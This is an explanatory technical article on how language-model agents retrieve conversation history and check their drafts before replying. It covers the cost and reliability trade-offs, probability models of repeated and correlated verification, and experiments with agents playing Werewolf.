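# Memory retrieval and self-verification in conversations of language-model agents: effects on factual reliability, and costs

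## How an agent looks back, revises and checks before it replies

A language model continues the text a program gives it. An agent combines a language model with a program that supplies instructions, memory and tools and lets the model act or speak over many turns. Shops use agents to answer customers, and researchers have agents play games against each other. Over a long conversation, agents make false statements and contradict what they or others said earlier.

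Developers try to make replies more reliable by adding steps before the agent sends them. The program can look up a few earlier messages and show them to the model (memory retrieval). The model can criticise its own draft and rewrite it (self-refinement), or judge whether the draft is right and accept or reject it (self-verification). These steps take extra computation, and a model that misjudges its draft may reject a right answer. Experiments are needed to show whether the steps make replies reliable enough to justify these drawbacks.

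### One turn, from message to reply

In an invented example, a furniture shop's agent has completed 39 turns with a customer, each consisting of one customer message and one reply. In turn 3, the agent confirmed that a sofa would be delivered on 14 March. In turn 12, the customer wrote "Could we make it the 21st instead?" and the agent answered "Of course". In turn 40, the customer asks for the delivery date.

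The model itself retains none of this between requests. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, so the program normally sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI describes its own text requests as stateless too. It also offers to store the conversation on its servers, but it still bills all the earlier text as input each time.

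The program has to decide how much of the message history, the full record of the conversation, to send. In the full-context approach, it sends the whole history at every turn. With retrieval, it searches the history and sends only the best matches. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026), the prompt placed five retrieved entries above the question and told the model to say so if they were not enough, but still to try its best to answer. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a more elaborate prompt for agents playing the deception game Werewolf. It contained the latest messages, some older informative ones, and a written reflection on the game so far.

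From this text the model writes a draft. Self-refinement then usually takes two more calls (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*). In the first, the model reads the customer's message and the draft and writes feedback. In the second, it reads the message, the draft and the feedback and writes a new version. Some systems skip the feedback and ask the model for a better draft.

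Self-verification produces a verdict on a draft rather than new text. If the verdict is "reject", the program prompts the model for another attempt. One check and any revision that follows it make up a round. The check can pass a wrong draft (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). A false rejection requires at least one more call to the model and may lead to a worse answer.

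How well a check works depends largely on what the checking model can consult. In an unaided check, which the literature calls "intrinsic", the model has only the draft and what it learned in training. A grounded check compares the draft with an outside source, such as a document, the message history or the rules of a game. An unaided check can't establish whether the sofa's delivery date is 14 March or 21 March, because the two dates are equally plausible.

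### Why the agent does not simply reread everything

One reason for retrieval is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in a single request. Providers measure it in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the limit covers the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning. In 2023 Xu and colleagues cited this limit as their reason for using retrieval. Windows have since grown, and forty turns about a sofa fit easily, but longer records can still exceed the limit. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited their full-context histories to the most recent 100,000 tokens to leave room for the question and answer.

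Rereading the whole conversation also takes more tokens as the conversation gets longer. If the instructions take *s* tokens, each new message *q* tokens and each complete past turn *m* tokens, the input at turn *t* is *s* + *q* + *m*(*t* − 1) tokens, and the total over *T* turns is *T*(*s* + *q*) + *mT*(*T* − 1)/2. The last term grows with the square of the conversation's length. If the agent instead retrieves a fixed number of past turns, the total grows in proportion to *T*.

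Providers reduce this cost with caching. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input rate on Claude Opus 5.5 for text that the system has processed within the past five minutes, according to its *Prompt caching* price list. The discount applies only to the unchanged beginning of a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, its programming agent, explains that any change forces the system to recompute everything after it. Sending the full context suits this rule because each request repeats the last one and adds to its end. Retrieved messages change from turn to turn, so they mostly miss the discount.

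Even if rereading were cheap, models could still overlook details. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw four flagship models give up or offer hesitant wrong answers long before their context windows were full. These two studies used questions about documents and long searches for information, not dialogue. Zhou and colleagues did test conversations, and their model answered 22.2% of questions correctly with full context and 78.0% with ten retrieved messages. The gap would probably be smaller for a flagship model, since they used a fairly small open model and had cut off the oldest part of some histories.

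### Three ways to find the right message

Keyword search looks for messages that share words with the query. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score over the query's words *w*:

score = Σ idf(*w*) · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* · *L*/*A*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the message, *L* is the message's length, *A* is the average message length, and *k* and *b* are constants that the designer chooses. The factor idf(*w*) is large for rare words. A message therefore scores high if it contains the query's unusual words, but each repetition adds less, and a longer message scores lower for the same matches. This method can miss relevant messages that use different words from the query. For example, a search for "delivery date" finds turn 3 of the sofa conversation but misses turn 12, which contains neither word.

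Search by meaning uses embeddings. A separate model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues), so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The program ranks messages by the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the message's, which is 1 when the directions coincide. This handles paraphrase well but is less precise with names. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) gives the example of a question about a trip to the Amalfi Coast, where BM25 matches the name exactly, while a search by meaning may return any memory about travel.

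Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the lists. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Yuan and colleagues averaged 57.1% accuracy with BM25 keyword search, 73.4% with embeddings, and 77.2% when another model call reranked the results of both. Keyword search can perform poorly alone and still find messages that other tools miss. This could explain the seemingly opposite result in *MemPro* (2026), where removing keyword search from a system with three search tools lowered accuracy on LoCoMo questions by almost 13 points, whereas removing embeddings lowered it by little more than 2.

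The third approach is to have a model write notes. After each session it extracts facts, compares each one with similar stored facts, and adds it, updates an old entry or does nothing. Ideally, the note about the sofa would now give 21 March instead of the old date. But the model may miss a fact, and Yuan and colleagues warned it in their extraction prompt that any missed fact is "lost forever". Writing notes can also take many model calls. Zhou and colleagues ran six such systems on two benchmarks. Before answering any questions, the systems averaged between 34 and 988 model calls per conversation on one benchmark and between 4.5 and 573 on the other, while searching the raw messages needed none.

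An agent can also run the search itself. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026), the model chooses its own search words, looks at the results, searches again and saves useful fragments. A separate step then generates the answer from only those fragments, arranged in date order. After finding turn 3 this way, an agent could search for later changes.

An agent would have good reason to check for outdated messages before it replies, because they cause problems for every method. *SAGE* (2026) describes a question about a man's latest health status. The store held the newest entry, "Poor", but the search returned an older one, and the model answered "Highly Positive". *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested plain retrieval on changing facts about software. When forced to answer, the model gave the superseded value in 15 to 40% of cases. Deleting superseded values from the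 store before the search reduced this to 0 to 3%.

A system can delete outdated information only if it notices that something has changed. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations in which a later remark cancels an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The best model they tested handled 55.2% of such questions correctly.

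### False about the world, false about the conversation

"You moved the delivery to 21 March" describes the conversation, whereas "The sofa will arrive on 21 March" describes the world and is false if the lorry has broken down. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality errors, which are errors about the world, from faithfulness errors, which are departures from the supplied text. It notes that papers use several overlapping sets of terms. An example of a factuality error in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) is a reply that lists the nonexistent "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the twentieth century.

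Studies often put both kinds into one score, although they can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the shop's agent said in turn 8 that the sofa's frame was solid oak, and it is in fact veneer. Repeating the claim in turn 40 keeps the agent consistent, meaning that its statements agree with what it said and did before. Telling the truth makes it inconsistent. The steps before a reply differ in which error they can reach:

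| Step | What the model reads | Error about the world | Error about the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the history | New message, selected earlier messages | No protection; may bring back an old mistake | Prevents it if the search finds the right message |
| Self-refinement or check, unaided | New message, draft | Catches it only if the model knows better than its draft | Catches only contradictions inside the draft |
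| Check against the history | Draft, earlier messages | Misses it | Catches it if the decisive message is there |
| Check against a document or database | Draft, outside record | Catches it if the record is right and covers the point | Catches it only if the record includes what the parties agreed |

### Measuring reliability and cost

The most direct way to measure factual accuracy is to split an agent's replies into separate claims, look each one up in a trusted source, and report the share that the source supports. This is slow. An agent can also score well by saying very little. *PICon* (2026), a method for questioning agents that play a character, guards against this by taking the harmonic mean of how often the agent makes checkable claims and how often those claims are not refuted. An agent with rates of 0.1 and 1.0 would score only 0.18. *PICon* scores contradictions of earlier replies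 separately.

Memory benchmarks instead ask questions about past messages and use a language model as a judge to grade the answers. Counting shared words would take less computation but measures accuracy poorly. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a word-overlap score rose only from 0.168 to 0.221 while judged accuracy rose by 20 points. Chao and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. Researchers still need to check how judges are set up, since Zhou and colleagues had to repair one benchmark's published grading prompt, which left out the question.

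A judge can also look for contradictions directly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the judge reads each new line and lists the speaker's earlier lines that clearly conflict with it. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the judge scores consistency and correctness in separate calls.

The outcome of a game can be scored without a grader. Xu and colleagues ran 50 games of Werewolf per setting and measured how often the villagers won and how long the games lasted. But winning is a very indirect measure of reliability in a game where one side has to lie.

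Comparisons between systems can also mislead. Kamoi and colleagues call a test of self-correction unfair if the system can use a search engine to check its answer but not to draft it, because the search engine alone could account for the gain.

Researchers can measure cost in model calls, tokens or seconds. Model calls are the easiest to count. Token counts are more informative, but researchers should count input and output separately because a provider may charge several times as much for output. Time matters to the waiting user, and a check cannot start until the draft exists. On one graphics processor, Zhou and colleagues measured 8.7 seconds per question with full context and 1.1 seconds with retrieval. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agents that control their own retrieval, define the designer's goal as the quality of the final answer minus λ times the summed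 cost of the steps, where λ is how much each unit of cost must improve quality to be worthwhile.

### The sofa, counted

This example returns to turn 40, again with invented quantities. Every call includes 500 tokens of instructions. A customer message takes 50 tokens and a reply 200, so a past turn takes 250. This is realistic, since *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) reports averages of 216 and 317 tokens per stored turn in two conversation datasets. Retrieval supplies five past turns. Each check reads the draft and everything the drafting call read, then returns a 50-token verdict. Anthropic charges 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5.

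| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 1 | 10,300 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Full context, previous request still cached | 1 | 10,300 | 200 | 0.7 |
| Retrieval | 1 | 1,800 | 200 | 1.1 |
| Retrieval and two checks, both accept | 3 | 5,800 | 300 | 2.9 |
| Retrieval and two checks, the first rejects and the model rewrites | 4 | 7,850 | 500 | 4.1 |

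Without caching, retrieval cuts the price by three quarters, but adding two checks cancels about half of that saving. Four checks that each accept the reply would make the turn more expensive than full context. Over all forty turns, full context uses 217,000 input tokens and retrieval without checks uses 68,250. If the customer answers within five minutes, however, cached full context is the cheapest method in the table. The figures exclude intermediate reasoning, which providers bill as output. Adding 500 tokens of reasoning to each of three calls would double the price of retrieval with two checks.

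The checks help only if they have the right evidence. Suppose the search returns turn 3 but misses the later change in turn 12, so the draft gives 14 March. Both checks compare the draft with the same five turns and accept the date because turn 3 supports it. To catch the error, the program would have to search again for later changes or check the draft against the whole history. The latter takes 10,500 input tokens, more than the full-context call that retrieval was meant to avoid.

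## What probability theory predicts about repeated checking

In the sofa example, two checks accepted the same wrong date because both read the same five turns. The value of another check depends on how often it is wrong and whether it repeats the mistakes of earlier checks. Probability theory predicts accuracy and cost from these quantities. The predictions differ between systems that rewrite the answer in every round and systems that discard rejected drafts and start again.

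### Rewriting the answer in every round

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two probabilities to describe how a model's answers change when it reconsiders them round after round. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right after a round. The critique score (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

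An answer can be right after round *t* because it was right before and survived, or because it was wrong and the model repaired it. Adding the two cases gives the accuracy after round *t*:

Accₜ = CL · Accₜ₋₁ + CS · (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and new errors cancel out. Setting Accₜ and Accₜ₋₁ to the same value, Upp, and solving gives

Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first equation leaves Accₜ − Upp = (CL − CS)(Accₜ₋₁ − Upp). Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by α = CL − CS, and after *t* rounds

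Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

If CL is 0.9 and CS is 0.3, the limit Upp is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to it. A model that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.66, then 0.696, then 0.718. A model that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.81, then 0.786. Upp is therefore a lower bound for the second model, although Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound.

The starting accuracy determines only whether accuracy rises or falls toward the limit, not the limit itself. How quickly accuracy approaches the limit depends on α, which measures how much the new answer depends on the old one. After ten rounds, almost none of the original distance from the limit remains if α is 0.2, compared with about 35% if α is 0.9.

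*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) derives the same relation for teams of agents, in terms of the error rate. If a round makes a right answer wrong with probability *c* and corrects a wrong one with probability *r*, it lowers the error rate only when that rate is above *c*/(*c* + *r*). In the example, this threshold is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

Repeated checking is therefore riskiest for accurate models, which have few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a round of checking repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points from the repairs and falls by 1.9 from the spoiled answers, for a net loss of 0.4 points.

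If the model never abandons a right answer, CL = 1 and the formula becomes Accₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ(1 − Acc₀), which approaches 100% over repeated rounds. From 0.60, with CS still at 0.3, accuracy would reach 0.72, 0.80 and 0.86 in three rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by ending the rounds as soon as an answer was right. A real agent can come close to this only with a very reliable grounded check, such as a program that applies the rules of a game.

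### How well the formula fits real models

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The eight sets of questions covered school mathematics, programming, general knowledge, reading, and instruction following. They asked the model each question again in each of five rounds and averaged over five sampled answers per question. They estimated the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with the measured one.

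The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without crossing it. In a further test, Llama3-8B was given right or wrong first answers in chosen proportions, so that its starting accuracy varied between 0% and 100%. Its accuracy converged to the same level each time.

The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell with each round. This fits the formula if the question makes the model give up right answers. In the worked example, a drop in CL from 0.9 to 0.7 would lower the limit from 0.75 to 0.50. Yang and colleagues suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest limit.

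The evidence is limited. The study tested only some of the 64 combinations of its eight models and eight datasets, because testing all of them would have been too expensive, and it assessed the fit by comparing plotted curves. The models, which are now several generations old, checked their answers without outside help. None of the question sets was a dialogue task. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to dialogue because it placed the correction requests in a running conversation. Performance levelled off there too, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions and later for longer text.

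The formula also requires CL and CS to stay constant from round to round. In the experiments, they do for any single question, because the prompt contains only the latest answer and so does not depend on the round number. This condition fails for an agent that keeps all its earlier drafts in view.

For a whole set of questions, it is an additional assumption that CS and CL stay constant from round to round. For example, a model might have 40 wrong answers, 20 that it repairs with probability 0.6 each per round and 20 that it can never repair. In the first round it fixes 12 of the 40 on average, so CS is 0.3. Only 8 of the remaining 28 errors are repairable, so CS drops to 0.17 in the second round. Yang and colleagues found both quantities nearly constant for Llama3-8B. However, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models recognised fewer of their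 right answers in later rounds, which would lower both CL and the limit.

### Retrying until a check accepts

CL and CS each combine two abilities, judging a draft and writing a better one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates them. In the paper's model, a program requests a draft and runs *t* checks on it. The program uses the draft if it passes every check, and otherwise discards it and requests a fresh one.

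Let ε be the chance that a draft is wrong, pₐ the chance that a check accepts a wrong draft, and pᵣ the chance that it rejects a right one. Assume for now that attempts are independent and that checks make mistakes independently. The probability that a draft is right and passes all t checks is aₜ = (1 − ε)(1 − pᵣ)ᵗ, and the probability that it is wrong and passes them all is bₜ = ε · pₐᵗ. An attempt therefore passes with probability sₜ = aₜ + bₜ.

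Since rejected drafts disappear, the accepted draft is wrong with probability bₜ/sₜ. The odds of wrong against right are

bₜ/aₜ = ε/(1 − ε) · (pₐ/(1 − pᵣ))ᵗ

The program needs 1/sₜ attempts on average. If a draft costs one unit and a check costs cᵥ units, an accepted draft costs

(1 + *t* · cᵥ)/sₜ

Suppose that one draft in five is wrong, a check passes 30% of wrong drafts and rejects 10% of right ones, and a check costs half as much as a draft:

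| Checks per draft | Chance that a draft passes | Accepted drafts that are wrong | Cost per accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 78% | 7.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.9% | 4.2 |

A correct draft is three times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.9 against 0.3), so each check divides the odds that an accepted draft is wrong by three. The benefit in percentage points shrinks quickly. The first check lowers the error rate by 12.3 points at a cost of 0.9 units, and the third lowers it by 1.8 points at a cost of 1.2 units.

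Aksu (2026) derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem in *Odds Law*. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is right by (1 − pᵣ)/pₐ, the acceptance rate for right drafts divided by the rate for wrong ones. If this ratio is 1, a verdict gives no information about whether the draft is right, so no number of checks will help.

Checking therefore improves accuracy only if pₐ < 1 − pᵣ, that is, if the check accepts wrong drafts less often than right ones. A check that rarely rejects right drafts may still be of little use. One that accepts 98% of right drafts and 95% of wrong ones would lower the error in the example only from 20% to 19.5%, while raising the cost by half. A check that accepts 70% of right drafts and 90% of wrong ones would raise the error to 24%. A developer who knew this could reverse the verdicts, as Aksu points out, but would need labelled answers to discover the problem.

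Small error rates add up over a conversation. Suppose an agent sends 40 replies, each with the risks in the table, and mistakes in different replies are unrelated. The chance of at least one wrong reply is 96% with one check per draft, 67% with two and 31% with three. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes five checks per draft, which uses 7.4 units per reply.

False rejections account for part of that computation. With five checks, a correct draft passes all of them only 59% of the time. The program can save some computation by running the checks in sequence and stopping at the first rejection, which Zhao and colleagues show leaves accuracy unchanged. In the example, this reduces the computation for three checks from 4.2 to 3.8 units. The saving is small because most drafts are correct and go through all three checks anyway.

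### When the program has to stop trying

A customer will not wait for unlimited attempts. Zhao and colleagues also analyze a program that makes at most *M* attempts and uses the last draft even if the check rejects it. With one check per draft, the error rate in the example is 10.4% with a limit of two attempts, 8.3% with a limit of three, and 7.7% with no limit.

The recurrence for rewriting gives the same 10.4% error rate. A correct first draft stays correct if the check accepts it, or if the check rejects it and the replacement is correct, so CL = 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.98. A wrong draft becomes correct if the check catches it and the replacement is correct, so CS = 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56. Starting from 80% accuracy, one round gives 0.98 · 0.80 + 0.56 · 0.20 = 89.6%.

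The agent can admit that it has no reliable answer instead of using a rejected draft. Aksu's version of the program does this once it has used up its attempts. With two attempts, it would leave 4.8% of questions unanswered and keep the error rate among the rest at 7.7%.

All of these figures assume that each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. This is doubtful, because a model that lacks a fact will probably still lack it on the next attempt. In the extreme case, the model always answers 80% of questions correctly and always answers the other 20% wrongly. On a question that the model can't answer, the check rejects seven drafts in ten, and with unlimited retries the program keeps trying until the check accepts a wrong answer. The final error rate is therefore 20%, the same as the average for a single draft, at a cost of 2.3 units.

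In this extreme case, an agent does much better if it declines to answer after a rejection. If it declines after the first rejection, 7.7% of its answers are wrong. If it retries once before declining, 11.4% are wrong, because the retry mostly gives wrong drafts another chance to pass.

Verdicts on different attempts can also be correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined eight attempts by a small Qwen model at each of many mathematics problems. The checker's mistakes on attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so a checker that misjudged one attempt was more likely to misjudge the others. By a standard formula, *n* verdicts with correlation ρ are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the eight verdicts were worth about 1.7.

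More attempts also don't improve the check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect check therefore limits accuracy, whatever the computing budget. In programming tasks, where tests served as the check, they found that weaker models' wrong programs passed more often. The best number of attempts was often below ten. In the worked example, a stronger model with a 5% error rate and no check would beat the weaker model with a check and unlimited retries.

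### Checks that make the same mistakes

The accepted error falls from 7.7% to 2.7% and 0.9% only if each check has an independent chance of catching an error. If the checks always agree, a right draft passes all of them with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, however many there are. Then aₜ is 0.72 and bₜ is 0.06 for every *t* ≥ 1, and the accepted error stays at 7.7%. The developer still pays for every check, so the cost rises from 1.9 units to 2.6 and 3.2.

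Real checks probably fall between these cases. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models them by giving each mistake its own chance of passing a check. Some mistakes are obvious, and others pass almost every time. The first check removes mainly the obvious ones, so the mistakes that reach the second check are harder to catch on average.

A small calculation shows the effect. If half of the wrong drafts pass a check with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.5, the average is 0.3. Two independent checks would let 0.3² = 9% of wrong drafts through. Here they let through the average of 1% and 25%, which is 13%. Applying Han's model to the worked example, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong draft and false rejections still independent, gives the middle column below:

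| Checks per draft | Error if checks are independent | Error with correlation 0.3 | Error if checks always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 7.7% |

A developer who measures one check and extrapolates as if further checks were independent will underestimate the errors that remain, by a factor that grows with every check. In Han's example, half of the drafts are right, a check catches 70% of errors and never rejects a right draft, and the correlation is again 0.3. If the checks were independent, five of them would leave 0.2% of accepted drafts wrong, but the correlated model gives 4.7%. With ten checks, the correlated model gives 1.8%, about 3,000 times the rate under independence.

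Some mistakes may pass every check. If one in ten wrong drafts contains such a mistake, 2.4% of accepted drafts in the running example will still be wrong after any number of checks, even if the checks never reject a right draft. Han calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling.

Extra checks can do harm when the chance of a false rejection also varies from draft to draft. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted drafts that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. Few right drafts are safe from rejection, while some wrong ones almost always pass, so a long series of checks eventually removes more of the right ones. These examples come from formulas and simulated data, and Han had not yet applied the method to records from real models.

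### Why checks by one model share errors

If a model drafts a false statement because it learned something false in training, it checks the draft using the same false information. Asking again changes little except the random sampling of words. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favoured solutions resembling what they would have written, which made them worse at checking their own work and that of closely related models. As models got stronger, they became less effective at checking themselves but more effective at checking models from other families.

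Using another model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong. Pairs from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on the wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate pairs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

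*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated checks by the same model with checks by different models. It reports an error overlap of 0.78 for repeats, 0.54 for variants within one family and 0.32 across families. These figures deserve caution because the paper's other measures of association rise as the overlap falls, which is difficult to reconcile. Its rule for choosing the next check still makes sense. The rule is to estimate how much a check's verdict would add to the verdicts already in hand, then divide that by the check's price.

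By that rule, a weak check can be more useful than a strong one. Suppose the first check in the worked example has accepted a draft. A second check that always agrees with the first leaves the chance that the draft is wrong at 7.7%. A different check that misses half of all wrong drafts lowers it to 4.4%, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first check's and it rejects right drafts no more often.

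The evidence used in a check matters as much as the model. Two unrelated models that read the same five turns about the sofa would both accept 14 March, because those turns don't include the change of date. Searching again for later changes would give the next check a chance to catch the error, as would looking in the shop's delivery database, if it holds the new date.

Developers can measure the correlation between checks with fairly little effort. In Han's method, they collect wrong drafts from the agent, run the check twice on each, and count how often both checks accept. If a check passes 30% of wrong drafts, two independent checks would both pass 9%. If both passed 15.3%, the correlation would be 0.3. The drafts have to be the agent's own mistakes, because a check may easily catch other people's errors and still miss those the agent tends to make. Estimating how many errors would pass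 every check takes many more than two verdicts per draft.

### How often to check

An agent often takes several internal steps before it replies, such as searching the history, comparing dates and looking up an order. It can check each step, or check after every *k* steps and return to the last approved point if it finds an error. Checking more often takes more computation but leaves fewer steps to repeat after an error.

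Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval for a check that always detects an error somewhere in the stretch. Running and checking *k* steps costs *k* + cᵥ units. All *k* steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the program has to run the stretch (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ times on average. Writing β = −ln(1 − ε), the cost per completed step is

(1 + cᵥ/*k*) · e^(β*k*)

The first factor falls as the interval grows, because more steps share the price of a check. The second rises, because longer stretches fail more often. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives *k*² + cᵥ*k* = cᵥ/β, whose positive solution is

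k\* = ½(√(cᵥ² + 4cᵥ/β) − cᵥ)

Zhao and colleagues measured ε = 0.049 and cᵥ = 0.874 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic, which gives a k\* of about 3.8. Checking every four steps takes 1.49 units per step, compared with 1.97 for checking every step and 2.36 for checking every sixteen. Intervals of three or five steps take almost the same amount as four, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

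When errors are rare and checks require few resources, k\* is close to √(cᵥ/ε). An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore go about three times as long between checks. Engineers have used similar square-root rules since the 1970s to decide how often a computer should save its work in case of a crash.

The rule assumes that a check takes the same amount of computation however many steps it covers. If the checking model has to reread every step, the computation grows with *k*. When it is strictly proportional to *k*, waiting saves no computation on checks and increases the loss from each failure, so the best interval is one step. Checks on an agent's work will often have a fixed part, such as the instructions, and a part that grows with the text. Only the fixed part favours longer intervals.

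An agent can also combine both kinds of checking. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a 5% error rate per step. An imperfect check covers single steps, and a perfect check covers whole stretches but uses more resources. With only the perfect check, the agent uses 1.81 units of resources per step. With only the imperfect check, repeated often enough to keep the risk of failure over 1,020 steps below 5%, it uses 1.63. With one imperfect check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps, it uses 1.41.

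The program can delete a failed search or a bad draft and start again without the customer seeing it, but it can't take back a message the customer has read. If an agent with a 4.9% error rate checked its messages only after every fourth one, 18% of these groups of four would already contain a mistake. By then the customer might have arranged a day off work for the wrong date, and later messages from both sides might rely on the mistake. The formula counts only the work of repeating steps, so it leaves out the correction, the apology and anything the customer has done in the meantime.

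The agent therefore needs to check each message before sending it, even though this takes 1.97 units instead of 1.49. The same applies to internal steps with outside effects, such as issuing a refund or booking a lorry.

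## Experiments with agents that talk to each other in games

The formulas for repeated checking apply only when someone can tell right replies from wrong ones. This is hard in ordinary conversation because nobody keeps a complete record of the truth. In a game, the program logs every role, move, vote and message, so researchers can compare an agent's statements with what happened. The agents also speak in public over many turns, and the other players can hold them to what they said.

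Most of these experiments use games with hidden roles. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who remove one player each night. By day, everyone debates and votes to remove a suspect. In Avalon, players vote on a team for each of several quests, and hidden evil players try to join the teams and make the quests fail. In other experiments, agents solve a puzzle together or negotiate, as Meta's CICERO did in the board game Diplomacy in 2022.

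### Bluffs and errors

In the game Werewolf, it is good play for a werewolf to claim to be a villager. A test that counted every false statement as a failure would penalise such bluffs, so researchers need a way to tell them from errors.

In their 2023 work on agents that play Werewolf, Xu and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if it contradicts itself or makes no sense in the speaker's situation. In one example, a villager claims to have verified another player's role, which only the player called the seer can do. In another, the game's moderator asks an agent whom it wants to protect, and the agent answers that it will kill Player 1. They don't count lies about one's role or invented events that serve a purpose. For example, a seer that had learned at night that Player 1 was a werewolf told the others it had noticed Player 1 talking a lot, although it could not have heard this.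 The invention cast suspicion on the right player without revealing that the speaker was the seer.

Xu and colleagues suggest confirming that a false statement was a bluff by asking the agent for its reason, and they treat a sensible answer as strong evidence. But a model can produce a sensible reason for almost any sentence, including one it wrote by mistake, so the evidence is weak.

A better way to tell errors from bluffs is to check whether all players saw the event. Everyone knows who went on the last quest, so a false statement about it is unlikely to fool anyone and is probably an error. A false statement about the speaker's own role or secret action may be either, and readers can't tell which from the log alone. The AIWolfDial contest for Werewolf agents avoids this problem. Its judges score consistency but allow lies and contradictions that suit the agent's role, according to *Beyond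 What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026).

### Looking back in Werewolf

Xu and colleagues' agents ran on GPT-3.5 and played in groups of seven. Their prompts contained the latest 15 messages, a written reflection, and older messages ranked by fixed rules. A message that told the agent its role scored 5 points, news of an elimination 4, a revealed or suspected role 3, the use of a potion 2, and anything else 1.

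For the reflection, the model chose five questions from a list of nine for its role and added two of its own. Some were very basic, such as whether it was day or night. For each question, the program searched the agent's memory for messages with a similar meaning, and the model used them to answer. The model then summarized the answers, the latest messages and the messages selected by rules. When the agent also used advice from earlier games, a single statement took about twelve model calls. Seven of these answered the questions, and none checked the finished statement.

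Xu and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. Without the rule-selected messages, agents might treat dead players as alive or forget a role that someone had revealed. Without the reflection and the advice from earlier games, a player with a bottle of poison wavered between several suspects' possible motives, then poisoned someone who had voted against her. The researchers also sampled 50 outputs from each version and had a person judge whether each was reasonable. The full version had the most outputs judged reasonable.

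Fifty outputs are too few to rank versions that differ only moderately. If 80% of a version's outputs are reasonable, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Two such versions would have to differ by about 16 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The measure also mixes hallucinations with forgotten roles and strange decisions, so a higher score could mean truer statements or only better moves. The examples do show how GPT-3.5 agents could lose track of the game when part of the record was missing.

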